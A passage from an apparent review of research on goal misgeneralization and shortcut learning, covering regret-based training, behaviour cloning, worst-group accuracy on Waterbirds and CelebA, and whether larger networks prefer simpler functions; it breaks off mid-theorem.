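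Both methods need an estimate of the best possible reward in each level. In some experiments, the researchers calculated this reward exactly. In others, they used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level, which is more realistic because designers usually can't calculate the best possible reward.

In most cases, the regret-based methods trained on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels occurred in the original distribution. When distinguishing levels made up 1% of that distribution, all of the regret-based methods succeeded in Cheese in the Corner, while ordinary training failed. Some also succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

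The other combinations also had thresholds, though usually lower than that of ordinary training. An adversary that only stores levels can't increase the share of a kind of level it has never encountered. But when ACCEL's edits were allowed to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it prevented goal misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution. These edits created a new kind of level, so the result is consistent with the claim about same-distribution data.

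In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high reward there by chance. When the best result so far is well below the best possible one, the estimated regret is too low, and the adversary fails to select the levels that would correct the agent. Calculating regret exactly avoids this error, but it required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level, and no such calculation is available for most real tasks.

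The researchers placed the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze and found that some agents that did well on average still failed at particular positions. Training with regret-based methods took about twice as long as ordinary training for the same number of learning steps.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect this approach to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing the rare situations in which an agent fails. If so, greater capability could help with goal misgeneralization, but it would do so by changing the training data.

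### Brake lights and deeper networks

The results in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) seem to count against the argument. Behaviour cloning, which is imitation learning from recorded actions, is prone to causal confusion, and Yue and colleagues conclude that more data and larger networks may be a practical solution.

The first experiment used a very simple version of the brake-light example from de Haan and colleagues. At each step, the network receives whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on, and three random noise features, and it outputs whether to brake. The recorded driver brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. The light is on if the driver braked at the previous step, and obstacles stay in place for several steps.

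To measure whether a network responded to the obstacle or the light, the researchers calculated

$$c=\log p(\text{brake}\mid\text{obstacle, light off})-\log p(\text{brake}\mid\text{no obstacle, light on}).$$

With natural logarithms, a network that gives braking a probability of 99% in the first situation and 1% in the second scores about 4.6. A network that follows the light and reverses these probabilities scores about −4.6.

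All the networks with at least one non-linear layer approached the right rule during training, and deeper ones did so faster. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule can solve the task. Gradient descent with a suitable step size should eventually find a linear rule that fits these data, so the linear network may have failed because of the settings or length of training. The experiment is better evidence that depth speeds up learning on this task than that the task requires depth.

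Whether these results conflict with the argument depends on how closely the light matches the right action. When an obstacle first appears, the driver must brake but the light is still off. When the obstacle disappears, the driver must stop braking but the light is still on. Each obstacle therefore produces two cases that distinguish the light from the right action. If obstacles lasted 20 steps with gaps of 80 steps, for instance, the light would be wrong in 2% of steps.

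The brake light is therefore an imperfectly correlated proxy. Since the recorded driver never makes a mistake, only the obstacle rule fits the training data perfectly. More data should eventually favour that rule, as the crossover formula predicts. The two situations in the causality score are the same ones in which the light rule fails during training, so the score does not test the network on a new kind of case.

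The experiment would test the argument's main claim only if the light showed the driver's current action, so that it matched the obstacle at every step.

### Larger models that play video games

Yue and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in models trained on recordings of people playing more than 40 video games. These models receive the screen images and the player's earlier actions. At 20 frames per second, players often hold the same keys for many frames, so a model can predict most actions by repeating the last one. Repeating the last action is also an imperfectly correlated proxy, because it fails whenever the player changes action.

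The researchers trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on different fractions of about 500 million frames. They had no simple way to tell whether a model's decisions had the right cause, so they measured how much the model relied on the images. They replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the earlier actions unchanged, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed.

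Reliance on the images generally increased with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. This is evidence that scale can reduce reliance on an imperfect proxy in a fairly realistic setting, and it goes further than the maze experiments, which did not vary network size.

However, a model can rely heavily on images and still respond to the wrong things in them. The score kept rising during training even after models had begun to overfit and their predictions on new recordings were getting worse. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames scored higher than the same model trained on 500 million. The trend with data appeared when the researchers compared each model at its lowest test loss.

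The experiment also can't separate the effect of depth from that of size, because the 300-million-parameter model had 20 layers and the 600-million-parameter model had nine.

Better prediction did not always lead to better play. Yue and colleagues gave one model additional pretraining on about ten times as much video, using another model to estimate which keys the players had pressed. The first model's loss on the test recordings fell substantially, but human judges did not significantly prefer the way it played. The researchers suspect that some of the extra video taught it movements that didn't suit the games in the test.

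In the shooting game Quake, a model trained to copy human players can miss the purpose of an action. To leave a maze, the player has to press three red buttons on the walls. People often press them while turning, so a model that leaves out a press still reproduces most of the recorded actions and incurs little training loss. The largest model pressed all three buttons in only about 20% of trials. When Yue and colleagues gave it the instruction "press the red button", it succeeded in about 80%, although they ran only five trials under each condition.

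## Experiments that vary the size of classifiers

A shortcut is an easily learned feature that predicts the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. With image and text classifiers, researchers can change only the size of the network, keep the training data fixed, and count how many training examples contradict a shortcut. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2022 and used networks far smaller than today's. Their results seem to conflict, because larger networks relied more on the shortcut in one study but not in another.

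### Waterbirds and its worst group

The standard test is a set of images called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A network has to say whether each bird is a landbird or a waterbird. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
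|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly. The other 240 images are distinguishing cases, so the background is an imperfectly correlated proxy for the type of bird.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of which feature a network uses, because the background alone gives such a high score. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. A rule based only on the background would score zero in both rare groups, while a rule based only on the bird would do about equally well on either background. In the 2019 experiments, a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% on new images. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, which suggests it used both features.

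A low score in a rare group could have another cause, such as birds that are hard to recognize. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, checked this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test images scored 93.7% on the grey ones, so the backgrounds had caused most of its mistakes.

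### Larger models that memorized the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested how worst-group error changes with network size. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, on which they trained networks to recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour.

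In their main experiments, they minimized a reweighted loss instead of the ordinary average,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w;x_i,y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of a model with weights $w$ on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the share of training images in that image's group. Each group then contributes equally to the total. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as one landbird on land. To use this method, the designers must know which group each training image belongs to.

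On CelebA, the team varied the width of a small network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new images. As width increased, training error fell to zero and average test error also fell, but worst-group test error rose above 60%.

The Waterbirds experiment varied the number of features given to a simple classifier, rather than the width of a network. The team passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network, randomly combined its outputs into between 1 and 10,000 new features, and trained the classifier on those. The best model had 90 features and a worst-group error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

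Sagawa and colleagues attribute both results to memorization. A small model cannot memorize every training image. If it relies on the background, it makes mistakes on the rare groups, and the reweighted loss penalizes those mistakes heavily, so it has to learn something about the birds. A large model can rely on the background for most images and memorize the exceptions, using details that don't help with new images. Once it fits every training image, the loss on the exceptions is close to zero, so multiplying it by 62 makes little difference.

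The large model could also rely on the birds and memorize whichever images it still got wrong. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the solution that requires less memorization. They tested this in a simulation with 3,000 examples. The shortcut was very clear but pointed the wrong way in 10% of the examples, so relying on it left about 300 to memorize. The intended feature had no systematic errors but was noisy enough to mislead a classifier about 16% of the time, which left about 480. Large models used the shortcut, and their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the shortcut failed in half the examples, relying on it would have left 1,500 to memorize, and large models did better on the worst group than small ones.

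By this count, more data from the same distribution would not help. With 30,000 examples, a model that relied on the shortcut would have to memorize about 3,000, compared with about 4,800 for a model that relied on the intended feature. The shortcut keeps its advantage as long as the model is large enough to memorize the examples the shortcut doesn't fit.

The paper also proves a version of this for linear classifiers that have a large number of random noise features to memorize with. With enough of these features, long training finds the smallest weights that fit all the data with a fixed margin, whether or not the loss is reweighted. If $n$ is the number of examples and $n_{\min}$ the number of exceptions, then some classifier that uses the shortcut and not the intended feature satisfies

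$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2\le a+b\,n_{\min},$$

while every classifier that uses the intended feature and not the shortcut satisfies

$$\|w_{\text{intended}}\|^2\ge c\,n,$$

for positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. When exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut needs smaller weights. This resembles the comparison of description lengths, with the size of the weights in place of bits. Under the theorem's conditions, which include at most one exception in about 2,000 examples, the large classifier has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds. A classifier with no noise features can keep it below one quarter.

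Both the simulation and the theorem assume that the shortcut is the less noisy feature. A real network might rely on a shortcut because it is simpler, even when the intended feature is perfectly accurate. Sagawa and colleagues left that case to later work.

### Why discarding data helped

If the number of images a large model must memorize determines which feature it uses, then removing images might make it use a different one. Sagawa and colleagues randomly removed images until every group was the same size as the smallest, which left 224 images in Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA. They then trained models on the remaining images with the ordinary loss.

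Larger models now did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Among the networks trained on all the data with reweighting, the narrowest did best, with a worst-group error of 25.6%. The two networks had almost the same average error, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

In the reduced data the shortcut is wrong half the time, so a classifier relying on it would have to memorize half the images. Reweighting makes the exceptions count for more but doesn't change how many images a classifier must memorize under each rule. Discarding data helped here because it changed the training distribution. In a random 3.4% of CelebA with the original proportions, the shortcut would have been as reliable as before.

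### Ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reported in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that increasing model size does not harm worst-group performance under ordinary training. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of image network, and the size of BERT, an early Google language model. They tested BERT on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must determine whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

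Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of these comparisons. Size made little difference when the networks started from random weights. Pretrained networks steadily improved with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but not on two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers.

The 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues does not contradict this. Its appendix also covers ordinary training, where worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) attributes the harmful effect of width to ordinary training, but the effect came from the reweighted loss.

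| Study | Training | Starting point | Worst-group error as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Reweighted loss, all data | No pretraining | Rose from 25.6% to over 60% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Reweighted loss, all data | Fixed pretrained features | Rose from 26.6% to at least 42.4% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, both | Ordinary loss, all data | As above | High throughout |
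| Sagawa and colleagues, both | Ordinary loss, equal groups | As above | Fell |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary loss, all data | Random weights | Changed little |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary loss, all data | Pretrained, then trained further | Fell on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, changed little on CelebA |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the small models. Those trained with the reweighted loss do well because they have to handle the exceptions and cannot memorize them. With the ordinary loss, getting the exceptions wrong adds little to the loss, so small models do badly and there is less room for larger ones to do worse. Large models perform nearly the same on Waterbirds under either loss, with errors of at least 42.4% for the reweighted loss and around 44% for the ordinary one.

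The 2019 experiments show the same pattern without changing the number of parameters. The team added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped a ResNet-50 from fitting every image. The penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3% with the ordinary loss, but raised it from 76.9% to 84.6% with an objective that targeted the worst group's loss. Limiting what a model can memorize therefore helps only if the training objective gives the exceptions enough weight.

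Initialization probably explains another part of the difference. A deeper pretrained ResNet may have better features for recognizing birds, as well as more capacity to memorize. The random features that Sagawa and colleagues added to a frozen network increase that capacity without adding information about birds. When Pham and colleagues repeated that set-up with the ordinary loss, the error stayed near 50% even with thousands of features. They suggest that pretraining contributes to the gains but leave the question to future work.

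Larger pretrained models also remained far from reliable. In a summary of their results, Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds under ordinary training, compared with the 84.6% that Sagawa and colleagues reached in 2019 using group labels. But ordinary training reached 60.0% in the 2019 paper and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' main results. Because results differ so much between set-ups, it is safest to compare model sizes within a single study.

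All of these training sets contain exceptions, so none of the size comparisons tests a perfectly correlated proxy. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one, but with only one size of network. When they removed every exception from Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 was 38.4%. It was 73.8% with exceptions in 5% of images, and 91.9% with equal numbers of matching and mismatched backgrounds.

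LaBonte and colleagues later found that larger pretrained models generally do better on the worst group, but only with a suitable method of class balancing. Class balancing gives each label equal weight or an equal number of examples, and it doesn't require group labels. Discarding landbirds until there are only as many as waterbirds also cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, which harms accuracy on that group. In CelebA, by contrast, discarding portraits without blond hair keeps every blond man and raises the worst-group score.

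LaBonte and colleagues found that when they repeated images from the smaller class, worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed during long training. They believe the network overfitted after training on the same few pictures of blond men many times.

### Different rules from the same data and size

Models of the same size trained on the same data can learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new sentence pairs from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

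The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs that share the same words but differ in meaning. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. A model that assumes the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first gets every such pair wrong. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

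Random variation decided the outcome for some kinds of sentence pairs, but for others the data and the learning method consistently led to the shortcut. When the first sentence was passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers", and the second claimed that the senators did the helping, every run had learned a wrong rule and no model scored above 4%.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the many solutions that fit about equally well. To reduce it, they propose stronger inductive biases or training sets that represent more kinds of sentence. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the models that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. If so, further training on the same data might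 not move a model from one basin to the other.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using different random seeds. They also trained 30 copies of a much larger network, BiT, all starting from a single version pretrained on about 300 million images. Within each set, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points.

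| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger network, BiT, was far more accurate on every test. But its copies varied more on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones, and on two of the three unfamiliar tests they varied more than the smaller networks did. Two copies of BiT gave different answers for 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of the objects in unusual settings. BiT had both more parameters and more pretraining data, so the comparison cannot show which produced the improvement.

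In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether pretraining again from scratch makes a difference. They pretrained a BERT model with 340 million parameters five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The models' reliance on gender stereotypes varied with the random seed at both stages.

Larger models do not necessarily give more consistent results. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. Across runs, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. This was ordinary test error, so it doesn't show whether the runs learned different rules, and the larger model was known to be unstable in this kind of training. Still, with this much variation, comparing one run per size risks mistaking luck for an effect of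 scale. Pham and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating training on reshuffled data, and LaBonte and colleagues used three seeds.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned a great deal about birds. The last layer of an image classifier combines features from the earlier layers to produce an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

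Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. Most of the information needed for the task was already in the network's earlier layers, but the old last layer had given too much weight to the shortcut.

This was partly true even when the shortcut never failed in training. The network that scored 38.4% after training without exceptions scored 94% on images with grey backgrounds. However, it had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognize birds there. The team therefore trained other networks from random weights on pairs of pictures stacked one above the other. The top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, an easy shortcut, and the bottom one was harder to classify. When the shortcut was perfect, the networks scored zero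 in their worst group. A new last layer could still recover the right answer with high accuracy if the bottom picture showed a digit or an item of clothing, but it worked less well if the bottom picture was a photograph of a car or truck.

These results qualify the memorization account, because a network can memorize exceptions and still learn the intended feature. They also show that a network can represent a feature that doesn't determine its output, much as a system can understand a goal without pursuing it. Retraining the last layer corrects this only if the data includes images that distinguish the intended feature from the background. More images in the original proportions would still reward reliance on the background.

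Later researchers also found limits to last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy in the worst-performing group but leaves the classifier susceptible to shortcuts.

### Removing shortcuts before adding layers

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (May 2026), Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on logic puzzles. Each puzzle consists of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and the transformer has to decide whether a particular statement follows from them. Vompa and Tammet changed the data first and the size of the transformers afterwards.

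Randomly generated puzzles contain shortcuts. In one set, the number of times the statement appeared in the puzzle correlated with the right answer at 0.43, so a network could do fairly well by counting. Vompa and Tammet added altered copies of the puzzles that had the opposite answer but nearly the same counts. This reduced the correlation to 0.08 in the combined data.

They then increased the number of layers from 8 to 128 without adding training data, and compared direct answers with answers given after writing out each step of the deduction. With enough layers, direct answers became about as accurate as step-by-step ones, even on puzzles with a different structure from those in training. This held only for deductions of up to six steps, the longest in the training data. On longer ones, writing out the steps still worked better.

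In networks with eight layers, using the altered copies to remove the shortcuts raised the accuracy of direct answers on differently structured puzzles by about 7 percentage points when training also included written-out deductions. Without those deductions, the altered copies made no clear difference on puzzles of up to six steps. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network relying entirely on shortcuts has nothing useful to learn from once they are gone. The kind of enlargement also mattered, since adding capacity within each layer gave the standard networks no consistent benefit.

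The altered copies weakened the correlations of individual features, but a network might still exploit combinations of features. The networks of different depths were trained on the altered data, with written-out deductions included, so comparing them does not show whether extra layers alone would have made networks rely less on the original shortcuts.

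## Whether larger networks prefer simpler functions

If every practice room has a blue recycling bin, the training data fit both of the robot's possible goals equally well, but the biases of the network and its training method can still determine which one it learns. Many researchers believe larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple functions. If so, adding parameters could make one goal more likely without ruling out the other.

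A model can prefer simple functions even when it has enough parameters to fit data in complicated ways. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with curve fitting. A polynomial with powers of $x$ up to the 150th can pass through almost any set of points. But suppose training adds a penalty of $\sum_j 2^j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the weight on the $j$-th power. A weight on the tenth power then adds 1,024 times as much penalty as an equal constant term. If the points lie on a straight line, the fit with the lowest penalty is a straight line, even though the model could also fit them with a much more complicated curve. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because it penalizes some functions more than others without excluding any.

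Neural networks usually have no penalty like this, so their preference for simple functions needs another explanation.

### Why simple functions take up more room

Many different parameter settings can make a network compute the same function. Suppose a network computes a simple function whenever ten of its parameters have particular values, each specified to eight bits, regardless of the other parameters. A random setting then produces that function with probability about $2^{-80}$. If a more complex function requires twenty such parameters, its probability is about $2^{-160}$. The simple function therefore takes up about $10^{24}$ times as much of the parameter space.

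Adding a million unused parameters to this example would not change the ratio, because it would give both functions the same extra freedom. Size can strengthen the preference only if something else changes as the network grows.

Wilson's explanation is that flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, take up a larger share of parameter space in larger networks. If one region of low loss is twice as wide as another in every direction, it has 1,024 times the volume with ten parameters and about $10^{30}$ times the volume with 100. So if flat regions stay wider as a network grows, training becomes much more likely to end in one. Flat solutions also tend to have short descriptions, because a parameter that can vary freely doesn't need to be stored precisely.

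A linear model shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose each input feature is the right answer plus its own random noise, with a standard deviation of 1. A model with about as many features as training examples may need large, irregular weights to fit every example. With many more features, the solution with the smallest weights comes close to averaging them. Averaging 100 features reduces the noise to 0.1, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.01. However, averaging removes only noise that differs from feature to feature, so if every feature reflected the colour of the bin, the average would too.

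### Measurements of trained networks

Wilson gathers three kinds of evidence that larger networks end up simpler. One is that trained models with more parameters can compress to a smaller total size than models with fewer.

Another is effective dimensionality, which estimates how many parameters the data have actually determined. It is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha},$$

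where each $\lambda_i$ measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction and $\alpha$ sets the scale for what counts as sharp. With $\alpha=1$ and curvatures of 99, 9 and 0.01, the total is about 1.9, so the data have determined roughly two of the three directions. Maddox and colleagues measured this in 2020 for image networks of increasing width. Effective dimensionality rose until the networks were large enough to fit all the training data, then fell as they became wider still. Error on new images fell with it in that second phase.

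The third kind of evidence comes from language models. Goldblum and colleagues found that larger models generate sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. A long string that repeats 01 has lower complexity than a string of random digits of the same length.

These results support the trend, but they don't all concern the same thing. The complexity of what a language model writes is different from the complexity of the function it has learned. Effective dimensionality begins to fall only when a network can fit all its training data, and Wilson notes that many large language models can't. Wilson also says it is an open question why larger models have a stronger bias.

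### A preference that exists before training

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured the preference in networks that had not yet been trained. They used functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so each function amounts to a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ such lists. The researchers estimated the complexity $K(f)$ of each function from how well a compression method could shorten its list. They then set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and counted the functions that it computed. The probabilities roughly followed

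$$P(f)\propto 2^{-K(f)}.$$

Each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability but doubles the number of functions. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. If the bias toward simplicity were slightly weaker, with a function's probability falling as $2^{-0.9K}$ for a complexity of $K$ bits, functions with a complexity of 100 bits would together be about 1,000 times as probable as the simplest ones.

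To test whether this bias explains good generalization, the researchers weakened it by giving some networks larger random starting weights. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the rest. Networks with the weaker bias made far more errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

The same work gives little evidence that size drives the preference. The small networks behaved much like theoretical networks of infinite width, and Mingard and colleagues conclude that size "is not an important factor" in why networks generalize at all, though width may matter for finer differences in performance. Adding layers weakened the bias, the opposite of the effect Wilson describes, and increased errors on handwritten digits and small photographs. This result comes from networks whose units use the tanh function. Networks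 with ReLU units, a common alternative, kept almost the same bias when the researchers changed the starting weights.

A preference for simplicity can also be too strong. Networks with the stronger bias most often learned a function simpler than the target. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes an earlier finding that transformers have such an extreme simplicity bias that researchers can construct noisy data sets that transformers fail to learn from.

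### Parameter space or gradient descent

If solutions that generalize well occupy more of parameter space than those that don't, a network chosen at random from all those that fit the training data should usually generalize well. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues that supports this. They repeatedly set a network's parameters at random until it fit every training example. Networks found this way seemed to generalize about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

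*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced that result to unusual starting weights, which made SGD stop improving too early. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, randomly sampled networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images. SGD averaged 83.6% with the unusual starting weights but 96.3% with better ones.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Extra width improved networks trained by SGD but made little difference to randomly sampled networks, or to the chance that a random network would fit the training data. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD. Extra layers made randomly sampled networks worse, and made networks trained by SGD worse or left them unchanged. They used at most 32 training images, because the number of random guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. They do not claim that depth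 is harmful when data are plentiful.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied training sets of up to 600 images. They allowed each parameter only two values, +1 or −1, and used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. The results below, for handwritten digits, compare a base network with one that has twice as many parameters. The random-sampling figure is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image.

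| Training images | Random sampling, base | Random sampling, wider | Gradient descent, base | Gradient descent, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 30.9% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 68.7% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 77.1% | 88.5% | 89.0% |

As the data grew, gradient descent's advantage in the base network fell from about 30 points to 13.5. Width did help random sampling here, by a little over two points each time. On pictures of clothing, the changes were smaller (+1.7, −0.1 and +0.8 points), and the effect of depth was mixed. Pakman and colleagues think their findings on width disagree with Peleg and Hein's because of the particular networks and images used.

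*High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) also reports that solutions that generalize well occupy a larger part of the parameter space. Typical solutions even outperformed those found by methods such as SGD, but the advantage was greater in narrower networks. The gap could be smaller in wide networks because SGD improves with width, so it does not necessarily mean that wide networks have a weaker bias toward good solutions.

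Gradient descent may also push networks towards flatter solutions. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research suggesting that instabilities during training have this effect.

For the robot, it matters where the preference comes from. In the Bayesian account, the odds between two goals that fit the training data equally well depend only on how much of the parameter space produces each one. If width acts mainly through SGD, those volumes won't predict which goal a large network learns, and changing the starting weights or training settings might change the outcome.

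The sampling experiments also measured accuracy on new cases, not simplicity. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a solution generalizes well depends on the cases used to test it. None of these experiments tested which of two rules networks of different sizes learn when both rules fit the training data equally well.

### The simplicity bias hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose a simplicity bias hypothesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data, "and the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". Larger models can fit the same data in more ways, but on this view they tend towards the few simple ones and so become more alike.

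Huh and colleagues measured how alike the models were. A network represents each image or sentence internally as a list of numbers, which places some items close together and others far apart. The researchers took the nearest neighbours of an item in one network and counted how many were also its nearest neighbours in another. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks agreed more with each other. The researchers also compared how language models represented captions with how vision models represented the matching pictures. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, although the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers leave open whether this score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

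"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" cites earlier work to support the simplicity bias hypothesis. It also gives two other reasons why models might become more alike: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and a larger model is more likely to be able to compute the best one. Its measurements of similarity between models do not show how much each of the three contributes.

Models whose representations converge may still behave differently. Kirichenko and colleagues made image classifiers rely less on backgrounds by retraining only the last layer, leaving the representations beneath it unchanged. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems trained for many tasks, and accept that shortcuts may work for a system built for one purpose. They expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them. A model that accurately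 reflected the data from the practice rooms would still reflect the fact that recycling bins there are blue.

### Measures of simplicity that disagree

The studies above use "simple" in several senses, including a short description, flatness, a small norm (the overall size of the weights), and learning that takes few examples or few training steps.

The same function can have a different flatness and norm depending on the weights used to compute it. For example, suppose a network computes $w_2\max(0,w_1x)$. With both weights equal to 1, the sum of their squares is 2. With $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$, the network gives the same output for every input, but the sum of squares is about 100. If the one training example requires an output of 1 for an input of 1, the squared error also curves 50 times as sharply at the second setting. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*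 (2026) avoids this problem by approximating the learned function with a polynomial and penalizing its higher powers. Wilson accepts that flatness depends on how a network's parameters are written, but argues that its link to generalization is real because flatter solutions are more compressible.

Peleg and Hein had a similar problem when they compared networks of different widths. Loss alone is a poor basis for comparison, because scaling up the weights of a network that fits its data lowers the loss without changing any answers. When they corrected for this using the weight norms, randomly sampled networks with similar losses appeared to improve with width, but the same networks appeared to get worse when the correction used the output's sensitivity to changes in the input.

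A function with a shorter description can be slower to learn than one with a longer description. Suppose the input is a row of 1,000 switches, each set at random. One function outputs whether an odd number of 20 particular switches are on. Specifying those 20 switches takes only about 138 bits, but knowing any 19 of them doesn't help predict the output, so gradient descent gets almost no signal about which switches matter. Another function multiplies each switch's setting by an arbitrary weight and outputs whether the sum passes a threshold. Its 1,000 weights take 8,000 bits to specify at eight bits each, yet gradient descent can learn it far more easily.

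Marty and colleagues estimate description length by adding up a network's extra loss while it learns, so their estimate would probably rank these two functions by how easy they are to learn. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists other measures, including how straight the boundary between two classes is and how quickly the output changes from one input to another. A finding that larger networks are flatter therefore doesn't establish that they would learn whichever of the robot's two goals has the shorter description.

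### What a short description guarantees

Description length does have a precise connection to error. Suppose the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, such as 0 when the robot uses the right bin and 1 when it doesn't. Wilson presents a standard theorem by which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

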